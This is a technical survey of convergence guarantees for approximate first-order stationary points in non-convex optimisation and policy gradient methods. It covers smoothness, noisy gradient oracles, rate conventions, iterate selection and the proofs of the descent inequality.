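# Convergence to first-order stationary points in smooth non-convex optimisation and in reinforcement learning

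## Background: gradients, noise and the policy objective

Mathematical optimisation is the search for inputs that minimise or maximise a function. For convex functions, which are shaped roughly like a bowl, standard algorithms provably approach the lowest value. Most objectives in modern machine learning are not convex, so theorists usually prove the weaker result that an algorithm reaches a point where the function is almost flat. Such a point is an approximate first-order stationary point, "first-order" because the test uses only first derivatives. The criterion dates from the early days of nonlinear optimisation and is now also commonly used to assess policy gradient methods, the reinforcement learning algorithms that improve a program's behaviour by moving its parameters in the direction of higher reward.

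### Gradients and flat points

The basic problem starts with a differentiable function f of d real numbers, written together as a vector x, and asks for an x that makes f(x) as small as possible. In the training of a neural network the d numbers are the network's weights and f is its error on the training data. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of the d partial derivatives of f at x. It points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its length, the norm ‖∇f(x)‖, is the slope in that direction. Gradient descent walks the opposite way:

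x_{t+1} = x_t − η∇f(x_t),

where η > 0 is the step size. For f(x) = x² the gradient is 2x, so with η = 0.1 a start at 1 leads to 0.8, then 0.64, and on towards the minimum at 0.

A function f is convex if f((1−t)x + ty) ≤ (1−t)f(x) + tf(y) for every x and y and every t between 0 and 1, which means that the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, gives an equivalent condition for differentiable functions, f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ for every x and y, where ⟨·, ·⟩ is the inner product. If ∇f(x) = 0, this becomes f(y) ≥ f(x) for every y, so finding that the gradient is zero at x is enough to show that x is a global minimum.

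This inference fails without convexity. One example, from the *Optimization and Deep Learning* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, is f(x) = x·cos(πx) for x between −1 and 2. The curve falls from the left end to a local minimum near x = −0.27, rises to a local maximum near 0.27, falls to the global minimum near 1.09 and then rises to the right end. The slope is zero at all three points, but the function's value is about −0.18 at the local minimum and about −1.05 at the global minimum. Gradient descent with small steps ends at the local minimum from any start to the left of the local maximum.

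A flat point can also be neither a minimum nor a maximum. The function x³ has slope zero at 0, but it is higher on the right and lower on the left. Gradient descent from x = 1 slows as it approaches 0 and stalls there, although the function decreases without limit on the other side. Such points are called saddle points, after the two-variable case x² − y², which curves up along one axis and down along the other. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, usually distinguish these cases. A flat point is a local minimum if they are all positive, a local maximum if they are all negative, and a saddle if some are positive and some negative. The test can be inconclusive when some eigenvalues are zero. For example, x³ and x⁴ both have second derivative 0 at the origin, but only x⁴ has a minimum there. Dive into Deep Learning gives a heuristic argument that saddles should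 be more common than minima in high dimensions, because a minimum needs every eigenvalue to be positive.

### Why stationarity became the goal

Finding the global minimum would be better, but it can take impractically many function evaluations. Consider functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose value changes by no more than the largest change in any coordinate. By a theorem in Chewi's notes, a deterministic algorithm that evaluates such functions needs, in the worst case, at least ⌊1/(2ε)⌋^d evaluations to come within ε of the minimum. For ε = 0.05 that is 10^d, or ten billion evaluations for a function of ten variables. A hard case is a function that is flat except for a dip of depth 0.05 in one of 10^d cells. Neither values nor gradients in the other cells reveal where the dip is, because the values are all equal and the gradients are all zero. Extra smoothness weakens the bound but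 doesn't remove it. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) cites a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin that if the first p derivatives all change at a limited rate, the number of evaluations still grows at least like (1/ε)^{d/p}.

One might hope to escape by reading the formula of f instead of sampling its values. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) contains a neat counterexample. Given whole numbers a_1, …, a_n, let

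f(x) = Σx_i⁴ − (1/n)(Σx_i²)² + (Σa_i x_i)⁴ + (1 − x_1)⁴.

The first two terms together are never negative and vanish only when all the x_i have the same absolute value. The last term vanishes only when x_1 = 1. So f can reach zero only at a point whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, with signs that make the a_i cancel. Such signs exist for the numbers 3, 1, 2, since 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, but not for 3, 1, 1, where the minimum is therefore above zero. Anyone who can find the minimum value of this fourth-degree polynomial can thus decide whether the a_i can be made to cancel, which is a form of the subset-sum problem. That problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

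*On Approximate Computation of Critical Points* (Ahmadi and Hall, 2026) recounts that even finding a local minimum is NP-hard in general, including for low-degree polynomials, and so is deciding whether a given point is a local minimum.

Nearly flat points are easier to find. On smooth functions, in a sense defined below, gradient descent finds a point with gradient norm at most ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², regardless of the dimension d. The case for using near-stationarity as the criterion is largely that it is feasible. Carmon and colleagues write that for arbitrary smooth functions it is "certainly insufficient for any type of optimality". They defend it on the grounds that in several problems from statistics and engineering, such as matrix completion, all stationary points (or sometimes only those that also pass a second-derivative test) are provably close to global minima.

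### Smoothness

A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

For f(x) = 3x² the gradient is 6x, so L = 6. The condition limits how quickly the gradient can change. If L = 4 and the gradient norm at some point is 2, any stationary point is at least 0.5 away. The condition also bounds the error of the linear approximation f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ to f(y) by (L/2)‖y − x‖². A sufficiently short gradient descent step therefore cannot increase f, but a longer one can. On 3x², a step size of 0.1 multiplies x by 0.4 each time and converges, while a step size of 0.4 multiplies it by −1.4 and diverges.

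Many simple functions do not have a Lipschitz gradient. The gradient of x⁴ is 4x³, which changes by 1,324 between x = 10 and x = 11 and by 121,204 between x = 100 and x = 101, so no single Lipschitz constant L works for all x.

Ahmadi and Hall dispute the claim that stationary points are easy to find. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can take a cubic polynomial in n variables and return a point whose gradient norm is even slightly below the order of √n times the largest coefficient. This holds even when there is an exact critical point whose coordinates are all −1, 0 or 1. In a companion construction, each coordinate of the critical point is the square of the previous one plus one (1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and so on), so writing down even a coarse approximation takes exponentially many digits.

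The hardness result for cubic polynomials does not contradict the guarantee for gradient descent, which requires a function to be bounded below and L-smooth, because a cubic is neither. Ahmadi and Hall also prove a hardness result for sixth-degree polynomials that are bounded below, but these are not L-smooth over the whole space either. The claim that stationary points are tractable therefore seems to be shorthand for saying that they are tractable when L and the gap between the function's starting value and its minimum are moderate.

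Even then, reaching very high accuracy takes a lot of computation. *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (2023) shows that, for smooth, bounded functions of two variables, no algorithm can find an ε-stationary point in time polynomial in log(1/ε) unless FP = PLS. That equality would mean that every problem in a broad class solvable by step-by-step local improvement could also be solved in polynomial time. For functions of one variable, algorithms this fast do exist.

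### Noisy gradients

Computing an exact gradient may require a pass over millions of training examples, so practical algorithms use estimates. Theorists model this with an oracle, an idealised source that provides the algorithm's only information about the function. They measure an algorithm's efficiency by the number of queries it makes to the oracle and ignore the computation between queries.

A stochastic gradient oracle, given a point x, draws a random z and returns a vector g(x, z). In network training z would be a random handful of examples. Arjevani, Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, use the two standard conditions, which must hold at every x:

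- Unbiasedness: E[g(x, z)] = ∇f(x). The estimate is correct on average.
- Bounded variance: E‖g(x, z) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ σ². Its mean squared error never exceeds a fixed number σ².

For example, let f be the average of (x − 1)²/2 and (x + 1)²/2, so that its gradient is x. The oracle returns the gradient of one of the two pieces, x − 1 or x + 1, with equal probability. The mean of its answers is x, and the error always has size 1, so σ² = 1. At x = 0.1 the true gradient is 0.1, but the oracle returns −0.9 or 1.1, so a descent step goes the wrong way half the time. Averaging 100 independent answers reduces the mean squared error to 0.01 but takes 100 times as many oracle calls. Noise steeply increases the number of calls needed for high accuracy because the gradient is small near a stationary point and the noise is not.

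The bounded-variance assumption can fail even for a simple quadratic. For example, the average of x² and 0 has gradient x. An oracle that picks one of these two functions with equal probability and returns its gradient gives either 2x or 0. Its squared error is x² in both cases, so no fixed σ² bounds the variance for all x.

### The expected return of a policy

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), a distribution μ_0 over starting states and a discount factor γ ∈ [0, 1). The agent chooses action a in state s with probability π_θ(a | s), where π_θ is the policy and θ is a vector of adjustable parameters. In a large system θ would be the weights of a neural network, while in a small one it may be a table with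 one number θ_{s,a} for each state and action. The softmax rule turns the numbers in such a table into action probabilities proportional to exp(θ_{s,a}).

Running the policy for one episode produces a trajectory τ, the record of states, actions and rewards. Its probability is μ_0(s_0) times the product, over the steps h, of π_θ(a_h | s_h)·P(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h). The expected return is the average discounted reward over such trajectories:

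J(θ) = E[R(s_0, a_0) + γR(s_1, a_1) + γ²R(s_2, a_2) + …].

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at each of the first three steps and nothing later gives a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, J(θ) lies between −R_max/(1−γ) and R_max/(1−γ), so for γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1 it is at most 100. Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, keep trajectories finite by ending the episode after each step with probability 1 − γ. They add up the rewards without discounting, which gives the same expectation. For γ = 0.99, an episode lasts 100 steps on average.

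Reinforcement learning maximises J, so gradient ascent adds the step, θ_{k+1} = θ_k + η∇J(θ_k), and concave functions take the place of convex ones. The graph of a concave function never passes below the line segment between two of its points. Setting f = −J turns the problem back into minimisation and leaves the gradient norm, L and σ² unchanged.

J is not concave in general, and one cause is the softmax parameterisation. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a single decision among three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The softmax parameters (0, 0, 0) give each action probability 1/3 and an expected reward of 0.6667, while (ln 9, ln 16, ln 25) gives 0.518. Their midpoint, (ln 3, ln 4, ln 5), gives 0.5917, slightly below the average of the two endpoint values, 0.5923. If J were concave, its value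 at the midpoint would be at least that average. The non-concavity here comes from the softmax, because the expected reward from a single decision is linear in the action probabilities.

With more than one decision, the return loses even that linearity. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that amounts to a reward of 1 for choosing the right action twice in a row. A policy that chooses the right action with probability 3/4 at each step has a return of 9/16, and one that chooses it with probability 1/4 has a return of 1/16. The midpoint policy, with probability 1/2, has a return of 1/4, which is less than the 5/16 average of the other two. The return is therefore not concave in the policy, because it multiplies probabilities across steps.

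In reinforcement learning, the random draw is a trajectory whose distribution depends on θ, whereas in ordinary training, as in the coin example, the distribution of z is the same at every x. A standard formula gives an unbiased estimate of ∇J(θ) from a trajectory, but only if the policy with parameters θ produced it. Once the policy changes, the formula no longer gives unbiased estimates from old trajectories.

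### Rates and complexities

Results in this field are stated either as a rate, which bounds the gradient norm after T steps or samples, or as a complexity, which is the number of steps or samples needed to reduce that norm to ε. Both use big-O notation, in which a = O(b) means that a ≤ c·b for some fixed number c, a = Ω(b) means that a ≥ c·b for some fixed c > 0, and a = Θ(b) means that both hold. Õ(b) ignores logarithmic factors as well as constants.

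We convert a rate into a complexity by setting the bound equal to ε and solving for T. If the gradient norm is at most C·T^{-1/2}, then T = C²ε^{-2} steps suffice. With C = 1, the common rates give the following complexities.

| Rate for the gradient norm | Complexity | Cost at ε = 0.1 | Cost at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^{-1/2} | ε^{-2} | 100 | 10,000 |
| T^{-1/3} | ε^{-3} | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
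| T^{-1/4} | ε^{-4} | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

Gradient descent with exact gradients belongs in the top row. Carmon and colleagues bound the number of steps by 2LΔε^{-2}, where Δ is the difference between the objective's value at the start and its best possible value. For one-decision softmax problems with rewards between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues prove that L is at most 5/2. Δ is at most 1 in these problems, so 50,000 exact gradient steps are enough for ε = 0.01 however many actions there are. Stochastic gradient descent belongs in the bottom row, since it takes O(ΔLσ²ε^{-4}) noisy gradients when ε is at most σ. Arjevani and colleagues attribute the middle row to methods that exploit an additional assumption on the noise.

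The suppressed constants can be very large, especially in reinforcement learning, where powers of 1/(1−γ) accumulate. Agarwal and colleagues bound the number of steps that one exact-gradient method needs to bring the return, rather than the gradient norm, within ε of its optimum. The bound is of order ε^{-2} but also contains the factor (1−γ)^{-6}, which is a trillion when γ = 0.99.

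## What an ε-first-order stationary point is and how it is measured

An ε-first-order stationary point (ε-FOSP) of a differentiable function f is a point x with ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε. When maximising the expected return J(θ), the condition is ‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ε. For f(x) = 3x², whose gradient is 6x, the 0.01-FOSPs are the points within 1/600 of the minimiser x = 0.

An algorithm that uses noisy gradients visits different points, or iterates, on each run, and often only some of them are nearly flat. Its guarantee therefore depends on which iterate it returns and on whether the bound holds on average over runs or with high probability in a single run.

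### Which iterate to return

Most proofs for noisy gradients bound an average over the T steps of a run,

(1/T) Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} E‖∇f(x_t)‖²,

where E averages over the noise. For stochastic gradient descent on an L-smooth function with bounded variance, *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) gives a bound of order T^{-1/2} on this quantity when the step size is proportional to T^{-1/2}.

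Suppose a run has four iterates, with gradient norms 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Their squares average 0.09. The smallest square, here 0.01, cannot exceed the average, so an upper bound on the average also bounds the squared norm at the best iterate. An iterate picked uniformly at random has an expected squared norm of exactly 0.09. The last iterate has a squared norm of 0.25, and the average limits it only weakly, because one square out of T can be as large as T times the average.

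The average here is over gradient norms, not over iterates. Algorithms for convex problems often output the mean of the iterates, but without convexity the gradient at that mean can be large. For example, the function (x² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1. If two thirds of the iterates are at −1 and one third at 1, the gradient is zero at every iterate but about 1.19 at their mean, −1/3.

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, therefore return a random iterate. The choice is uniform if the step size is constant, and otherwise its probabilities depend on the step sizes. The algorithm can draw the index in advance and stop at that iterate, which halves the expected number of steps in the uniform case. If the run length is unknown, the algorithm can store one point and replace it by x_t with probability 1/(t+1), starting from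 t = 0. The stored point is then always a uniform draw from the iterates so far. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this technique, known as reservoir sampling, in *Adaptive Variance Reduction across Smoothness and Noise Conditions*.

Returning the best iterate would be at least as good, and with exact gradients it is easy. The deterministic method in *Mini-batch Stochastic Approximation Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization* (Ghadimi, Lan and Zhang, 2013) does this. With noisy gradients, the observed values don't reliably identify the best iterate. In the earlier example, the true gradient is x and the oracle returns x − 1 or x + 1 with equal probability. At the minimum, x = 0, the returned gradient always has norm 1, but at x = 1, where the true gradient is 1, the oracle returns 0 half the time. Picking the iterate with the smallest observed gradient would therefore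 often select x = 1 over the minimum.

Checking the gradient accurately at every iterate takes too many samples. Estimating one gradient to within ε takes about σ²/ε² samples, and stochastic gradient descent visits on the order of ε^{-4} points, so checking them all would take on the order of ε^{-6} samples. For ε = 0.01 and all constants equal to one, that is 10^{12} samples, compared with 10^8 for the run itself.

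In practice, people usually keep the last iterate. *Last Iterate Convergence of AdaGrad-Norm for Convex Non-Smooth Optimization* (2026) shows that this can change the convergence rate, not only the constant. It considers AdaGrad, which shrinks its steps as past gradients accumulate, on convex functions that may have kinks. After N steps, the best possible worst-case guarantee for the last iterate is of order N^{-1/4}, while the averaged iterate achieves N^{-1/2}.

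The prominent last-iterate results for policy gradients bound the return rather than the gradient. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (Cesani, Papini and Restelli, 2026) proves such a result under weak gradient domination, a condition that bounds the shortfall from the optimal return by a multiple of the gradient norm plus a fixed error.

### Confidence in a single run

A bound on the expected squared gradient norm still allows the gradient to be large in some runs. Ghadimi and Lan use Markov's inequality to limit how often this happens. If the expected squared norm is B, the squared norm exceeds 100B in at most 1% of runs. An expected squared norm of ε²/100 is therefore enough for the gradient norm to be at most ε in at least 99% of runs. But stochastic gradient descent reduces the expected squared norm only like T^{-1/2} in the number of samples T, so a hundredfold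 reduction takes 10,000 times as many samples.

Several shorter runs need fewer samples than one long run. By the same inequality, each run returns a point whose squared gradient norm is below 2B with probability at least 1/2, so the chance that eight independent runs all fail is at most 1/256. Ghadimi and Lan then draw fresh samples at each of the eight outputs, average the gradients there and keep the point whose average has the smallest norm. For a failure probability Λ, this two-phase method reduces the factor in the leading ε^{-4} term from 1/Λ² to log(1/Λ). The selection phase still has a factor of order 1/Λ, up to logarithms, but the number of samples it needs grows only like ε^{-2}. If large errors in the gradient estimates are sufficiently rare, that factor also becomes logarithmic.

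The samples must be fresh because the old ones helped produce the candidates, and reusing them would favour candidates whose errors happened to cancel. Jiang and colleagues show that, when selecting among three candidates with n fresh gradients at each, the expected gradient norm of the selected point is at most that of the best candidate plus √6·σ/√n. If σ = 1, 60,000 samples per candidate reduce the extra term to 0.01. Their three candidates come from stages designed for noisy gradients, for noisy gradients that also satisfy mean-squared smoothness, and for exact gradients. Selecting among them lets one algorithm attain gradient-norm rates of T^{-1/4}, T^{-1/3} and T^{-1/2} respectively, even when the setting is unknown.

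### The norm and the squared norm

Papers differ in what ε bounds. In the norm convention, which this report uses, ε bounds the gradient norm. Carmon and colleagues, Arjevani and colleagues, and Fatkhullin, Barakat and colleagues (2023, *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods*) also use it. Ghadimi and Lan use the squared-norm convention, which requires E‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ε. When ε is small, this is a much weaker requirement for the same value of ε. For example, ε = 0.01 allows a gradient norm of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

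Jensen's inequality links the two. It implies that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares:

(E‖∇f(x)‖)² ≤ E‖∇f(x)‖².

If the expected squared norm is at most ε², the expected norm is therefore at most ε. In the example with four iterates, a uniformly random one has an expected norm of 0.25, which is below √0.09 = 0.3. The converse is false. If a method returns a point with gradient norm 1 in 1% of runs and a point with zero gradient in the rest, the expected norm and the expected squared norm are both 0.01, so the expected squared norm is 100 times larger than 0.01² = 0.0001.

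To convert a rate into a number of samples, suppose that the expected squared norm after T samples is at most T^{-r}. Setting T^{-r} = ε² gives T = ε^{-2/r} in the norm convention, and setting T^{-r} = ε gives T = ε^{-1/r} in the squared-norm convention. The exponent is therefore twice as large in the norm convention. The last column of the table shows the number of samples needed to reach a target norm of 0.01, with every constant set to one.

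| Rate for the squared norm | Rate for the norm | Complexity, norm convention | Complexity, squared-norm convention | Samples for norm 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T^{-1} | T^{-1/2} | ε^{-2} | ε^{-1} | 10,000 |
| T^{-2/3} | T^{-1/3} | ε^{-3} | ε^{-3/2} | 1,000,000 |
| T^{-3/5} | T^{-3/10} | ε^{-10/3} | ε^{-5/3} | about 4,640,000 |
| T^{-1/2} | T^{-1/4} | ε^{-4} | ε^{-2} | 100,000,000 |

The squared-norm column gives the same sample counts if ε = 0.0001, the square of the 0.01 target. Entering 0.01 by mistake gives 1,000 samples in the second row instead of a million.

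Such mistakes are easy to make because the same results appear in both conventions. For exact gradient descent, Ghadimi and Lan give a bound of O(1/ε) steps, while Carmon and colleagues give 2LΔε^{-2}. In reinforcement learning, Xu, Gao and Gu (2019) prove a bound of O(ε^{-5/3}) trajectories for SVRPG in *An Improved Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*. Arjevani and colleagues credit an earlier method for ordinary stochastic optimisation with ε^{-10/3}, which is the same rate in the norm convention. Xu, Gao and Gu's follow-up, *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019), reduces the bound to O(ε^{-3/2}). The improvement is a factor of ε^{-1/6} in their convention and ε^{-1/3} in the norm convention. Both equal about 4.6 for a target norm of 0.01.

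Both conventions can occur in one paper. In *Momentum for the Win*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) study several agents that learn a shared policy. They state a bound of O(ε^{-3/2}/N) for N agents and specify in a footnote that ε bounds the squared norm. But they give the complexity of an earlier algorithm, HAPG, as O(1/ε³), as in the norm convention. With N = 1 the two bounds have the same dependence on accuracy, although the new one looks like a large improvement. The follow-up by Xu, Gao and Gu lists HAPG with the exponent 3/2.

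T must also count the same thing in every comparison. When T counts policy updates, the SVRPG bound falls like 1/T, as in the top row of the table. But each update uses a batch of trajectories, and the batches grow as the target shrinks. To bring the squared gradient norm down to ε, the algorithm needs O(1/ε) updates with O(ε^{-2/3}) trajectories each, or O(ε^{-5/3}) trajectories in total. It also periodically draws larger batches, which add a term of the same order.

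### Dependence on units

Whether a point is an ε-FOSP depends on the units of the objective and of the parameters. Multiplying every reward by c > 0 multiplies J and its gradient by c. This changes the set of ε-FOSPs but not the ranking of policies. For example, a researcher may multiply the rewards by 1 − γ so that the return stays between −1 and 1 when individual rewards do. With γ = 0.99, this divides every gradient by 100, so a policy whose gradient norm was 1 becomes a 0.01-FOSP even though its behaviour is the same.

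Rescaling the parameters has a similar effect. If φ = λθ are the new parameters, the objective becomes J(φ/λ), and by the chain rule its gradient is ∇J(θ)/λ. With λ = 10, the same policy has a gradient one tenth as large. Rescaling only some of the parameters can change which of two points has the smaller gradient. For example, if two points have gradients (0.03, 0) and (0, 0.02), the second gradient is smaller. Multiplying the first parameter by ten changes the gradients to (0.003, 0) and (0, 0.02), which makes the first smaller. Such changes leave the gradient unaffected only at points where it is exactly zero.

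Rescaling does not change the complexity bounds. If the objective is multiplied by c and all parameters by λ, then Δ becomes cΔ, L becomes cL/λ², σ becomes cσ/λ and the equivalent tolerance is cε/λ. These factors cancel in LΔ/ε² and LΔσ²/ε⁴, which are, up to constants, the numbers of gradient evaluations that gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent need. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without L and Δ.

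A natural scale for judging ε is √(LΔ). On an L-smooth function, an exact gradient step of length ‖∇f(x)‖/L lowers f by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). A step from the starting point cannot lower f by more than Δ, so the initial gradient norm is at most √(2LΔ). If ε is larger than that, the starting point is already an ε-first-order stationary point. For the one-decision softmax problems described earlier, where L is at most 5/2 and Δ is at most 1, √(2LΔ) is at most about 2.24.

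### Constrained parameters

When the parameters must stay within a set, the gradient norm is the wrong test for stationarity. For example, if a policy chooses once between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and θ is the probability of choosing the better action, then the expected reward is J(θ) = θ on the interval from 0 to 1. The optimum is θ = 1, but the gradient is 1 everywhere, so by this test no policy is an ε-FOSP for any ε below 1.

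The usual replacement is the gradient mapping. Let Θ be the closed convex set of allowed parameters and let P_Θ(u) be the point of Θ nearest to u. For a step size η > 0, the gradient mapping is

G_η(θ) = (1/η)·(P_Θ(θ + η∇J(θ)) − θ).

The gradient mapping G_η(θ) is the displacement in one projected gradient step, divided by the step size η. For minimisation, it is (1/η)·(θ − P_Θ(θ − η∇f(θ))). In the constrained setting, an ε-FOSP is a point with ‖G_η(θ)‖ ≤ ε.

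In the two-action example with η = 0.1, the step from θ = 1 leads to 1.1, which the projection returns to 1, so the mapping is zero at the optimum. The step from θ = 0.95 leads to 1.05, which the projection moves to 1, so the mapping is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The step from θ = 0.5 stays inside the interval, so the mapping equals the gradient, which is 1. Near the boundary the mapping depends on η. For example, at θ = 0.95 it is 1 for η = 0.01 and 0.05 for η = 1.

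Without a constraint, Θ is the whole space and P_Θ(u) = u for every u. The gradient mapping is then (θ + η∇J(θ) − θ)/η = ∇J(θ), so the ordinary definition is a special case. Xu and colleagues use it for policies with constrained parameters.

Projection does not amplify noise either. Ghadimi and colleagues prove that, with Euclidean distance, an error of size δ in the gradient changes the gradient mapping by at most δ. Their method averages several samples per step and finds a point with a small gradient mapping using O(σ²ε^{-4}) samples in the norm convention, the same order as stochastic gradient descent without constraints.

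## How smoothness turns gradient steps into a rate

The rates for gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent follow from an inequality that limits how much one step can change the objective f. Each step from a point with a large gradient lowers f by a guaranteed amount. These decreases cannot add up to more than the initial gap Δ, so only a limited number of iterates can have a large gradient.

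### The descent inequality

As noted earlier, if f is L-smooth, then for all x and y

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

This follows from integrating the gradient along the segment from x to y. At a fraction s of the way, the gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most Ls‖y − x‖. The gap between f(y) and the linear approximation at x is therefore at most the integral of Ls‖y − x‖² over s from 0 to 1, which is (L/2)‖y − x‖².

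Chewi takes this inequality as the definition of smoothness. Without convexity, it is a weaker condition than a Lipschitz gradient because it limits only upward curvature. For example, −x⁴ satisfies it with L = 0, but its gradient is not Lipschitz. The proofs for gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent need only the inequality, while the momentum proofs below also use the Lipschitz gradient.

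Substituting the gradient step y = x − η∇f(x) gives the descent inequality:

f(x − η∇f(x)) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(x)‖².

The guaranteed decrease is positive for step sizes between 0 and 2/L. It is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). For the earlier example 3x², L is 6 and 2/L is 1/3, which is why the step size 0.1 converged and 0.4 diverged.

### Exact gradients

With η = 1/L, the descent inequality rearranges to

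‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x_t) − f(x_{t+1})).

Adding this up over t = 0, …, T−1 cancels all the intermediate function values and leaves 2L(f(x_0) − f(x_T)), which is at most 2LΔ because f cannot fall below its best possible value. Dividing by T gives

(1/T) Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} ‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2LΔ/T.

The smallest gradient norm in the run is therefore at most √(2LΔ/T), and 2LΔ/ε² steps are enough to bring it down to ε. For Δ = L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 steps. In this example, every step from a point with gradient norm above 0.1 lowers f by more than 0.005, and f can fall by at most 1, so there are fewer than 200 such steps. These steps need not all come first, because without convexity the gradient can become small on a plateau and grow again on the slope beyond it.

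### Noisy gradients

Ghadimi and Lan proved the corresponding result for stochastic gradient descent, x_{t+1} = x_t − ηg_t, where g_t is the oracle's estimate of ∇f(x_t). The finite-time analyses they built on had relied on convexity. Their proof uses the assumptions one at a time:

1. Smoothness gives f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − η⟨∇f(x_t), g_t⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖g_t‖².
2. Unbiasedness makes the inner product equal to ‖∇f(x_t)‖² on average over the noise in step t.
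3. Unbiasedness and bounded variance together give E‖g_t‖² ≤ ‖∇f(x_t)‖² + σ². The expected value of f(x_{t+1}) is then at most f(x_t) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖² + Lη²σ²/2.
4. A step size of at most 1/L keeps the factor 1 − Lη/2 at 1/2 or more.
5. The lower bound on f limits the total decrease to Δ when the inequalities for all T steps are added up.

The result is

(1/T) Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ².

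The first term is large when the steps are too short to make much progress in T iterations. The second comes from noise and does not shrink as T grows. With L = σ = 1 and a step size fixed at 0.1, the bound on the average squared gradient norm never falls below 0.1, however large T is.

Steps 2 and 3 need the noise to have mean zero and bounded variance conditional on the current point and the history, but the noise in different steps need not be independent. Ghadimi and Lan's motivating problems include objectives for which the distribution of the random draw depends on x, as it does for the expected return of a policy.

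A larger η reduces the first term and increases the second. Their product, 2LΔσ²/T, does not depend on η, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at

η = (1/σ)·√(2Δ/(LT)),

and the bound becomes √(8LΔσ²/T). This step size is at most 1/L once T reaches 2LΔ/σ². For shorter runs the step size is 1/L, and the bound that covers both cases is 2LΔ/T + √(8LΔσ²/T). The squared norm thus falls like T^{-1/2} when noise dominates. By Jensen's inequality, the expected norm at a uniformly random iterate is at most (8LΔσ²/T)^{1/4}, the T^{-1/4} rate.

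Setting the bound on the squared gradient norm equal to ε² gives T = 8LΔσ²/ε⁴. With Δ = L = σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, noisy gradients require 80,000 steps of size 0.005, compared with 200 steps of size 1 for exact gradients. The ratio of noisy to exact steps is 4σ²/ε², so it grows from 400 to 40,000 when ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

The figure of 80,000 is higher than necessary because Step 4 replaces 1 − Lη/2 by 1/2, while the exact factor for η = 0.005 is 0.9975. Keeping the exact factor and rebalancing reduces the requirement to about 20,000 steps. The dependence on ε stays the same, and Arjevani and colleagues' lower bound shows that no method can improve it under these assumptions.

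The balanced step size depends on Δ, L and σ, which are rarely known. If η is c times too large or too small, but still at most 1/L, the bound on the squared norm grows by a factor of (c + 1/c)/2. This factor is 1.25 when c = 2 and about 5 when c = 10. Ghadimi and Lan point out that the L in the cap 1/L can be overestimated by a factor of up to √T without changing the rate.

### Weaker noise conditions

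Bounded variance failed in the earlier example in which f is the average of x² and 0 and the oracle returns 2x or 0. Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World*, replace it with a condition they call expected smoothness:

E‖g(x)‖² ≤ 2A(f(x) − f_inf) + B‖∇f(x)‖² + C,

where f_inf is a lower bound on f and A, B and C are constants. Bounded variance is the case A = 0, B = 1, C = σ². In the example, the mean square of the estimate is 2x², which is four times f(x) = x²/2, so the condition holds with A = 2 and B = C = 0.

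When the oracle samples from a finite set of training examples, the condition holds automatically if the loss f_i on each example is L_i-smooth and bounded below. This again follows from the descent inequality. A gradient step on f_i alone cannot take f_i below its lower bound, so ‖∇f_i(x)‖² is at most 2L_i times the gap between f_i(x) and that bound. Averaging over the examples bounds the mean squared norm of the sampled gradient in terms of f(x).

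The new term complicates the summation because the noise in one step can now multiply the expected gap f(x) − f_inf by up to 1 + LAη². The product of these factors over T steps stays below e ≈ 2.72 if η is at most 1/√(LAT). This limit on η shrinks like T^{-1/2}, as the balanced step size does, so the complexity is still of order ε^{-4}. However, the part of Khaled and Richtárik's bound that comes from A grows with Δ² instead of Δ.

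Later work relaxes the conditions further or strengthens the conclusion:

- *Almost sure convergence rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent and Stochastic Heavy Ball* (2020) uses expected smoothness to prove asymptotic rates that hold with probability one in a single run.
- *Towards Weaker Variance Assumptions for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) shows that, for smooth functions, expected smoothness implies an older condition that lets the noise grow with the squared norm of x.
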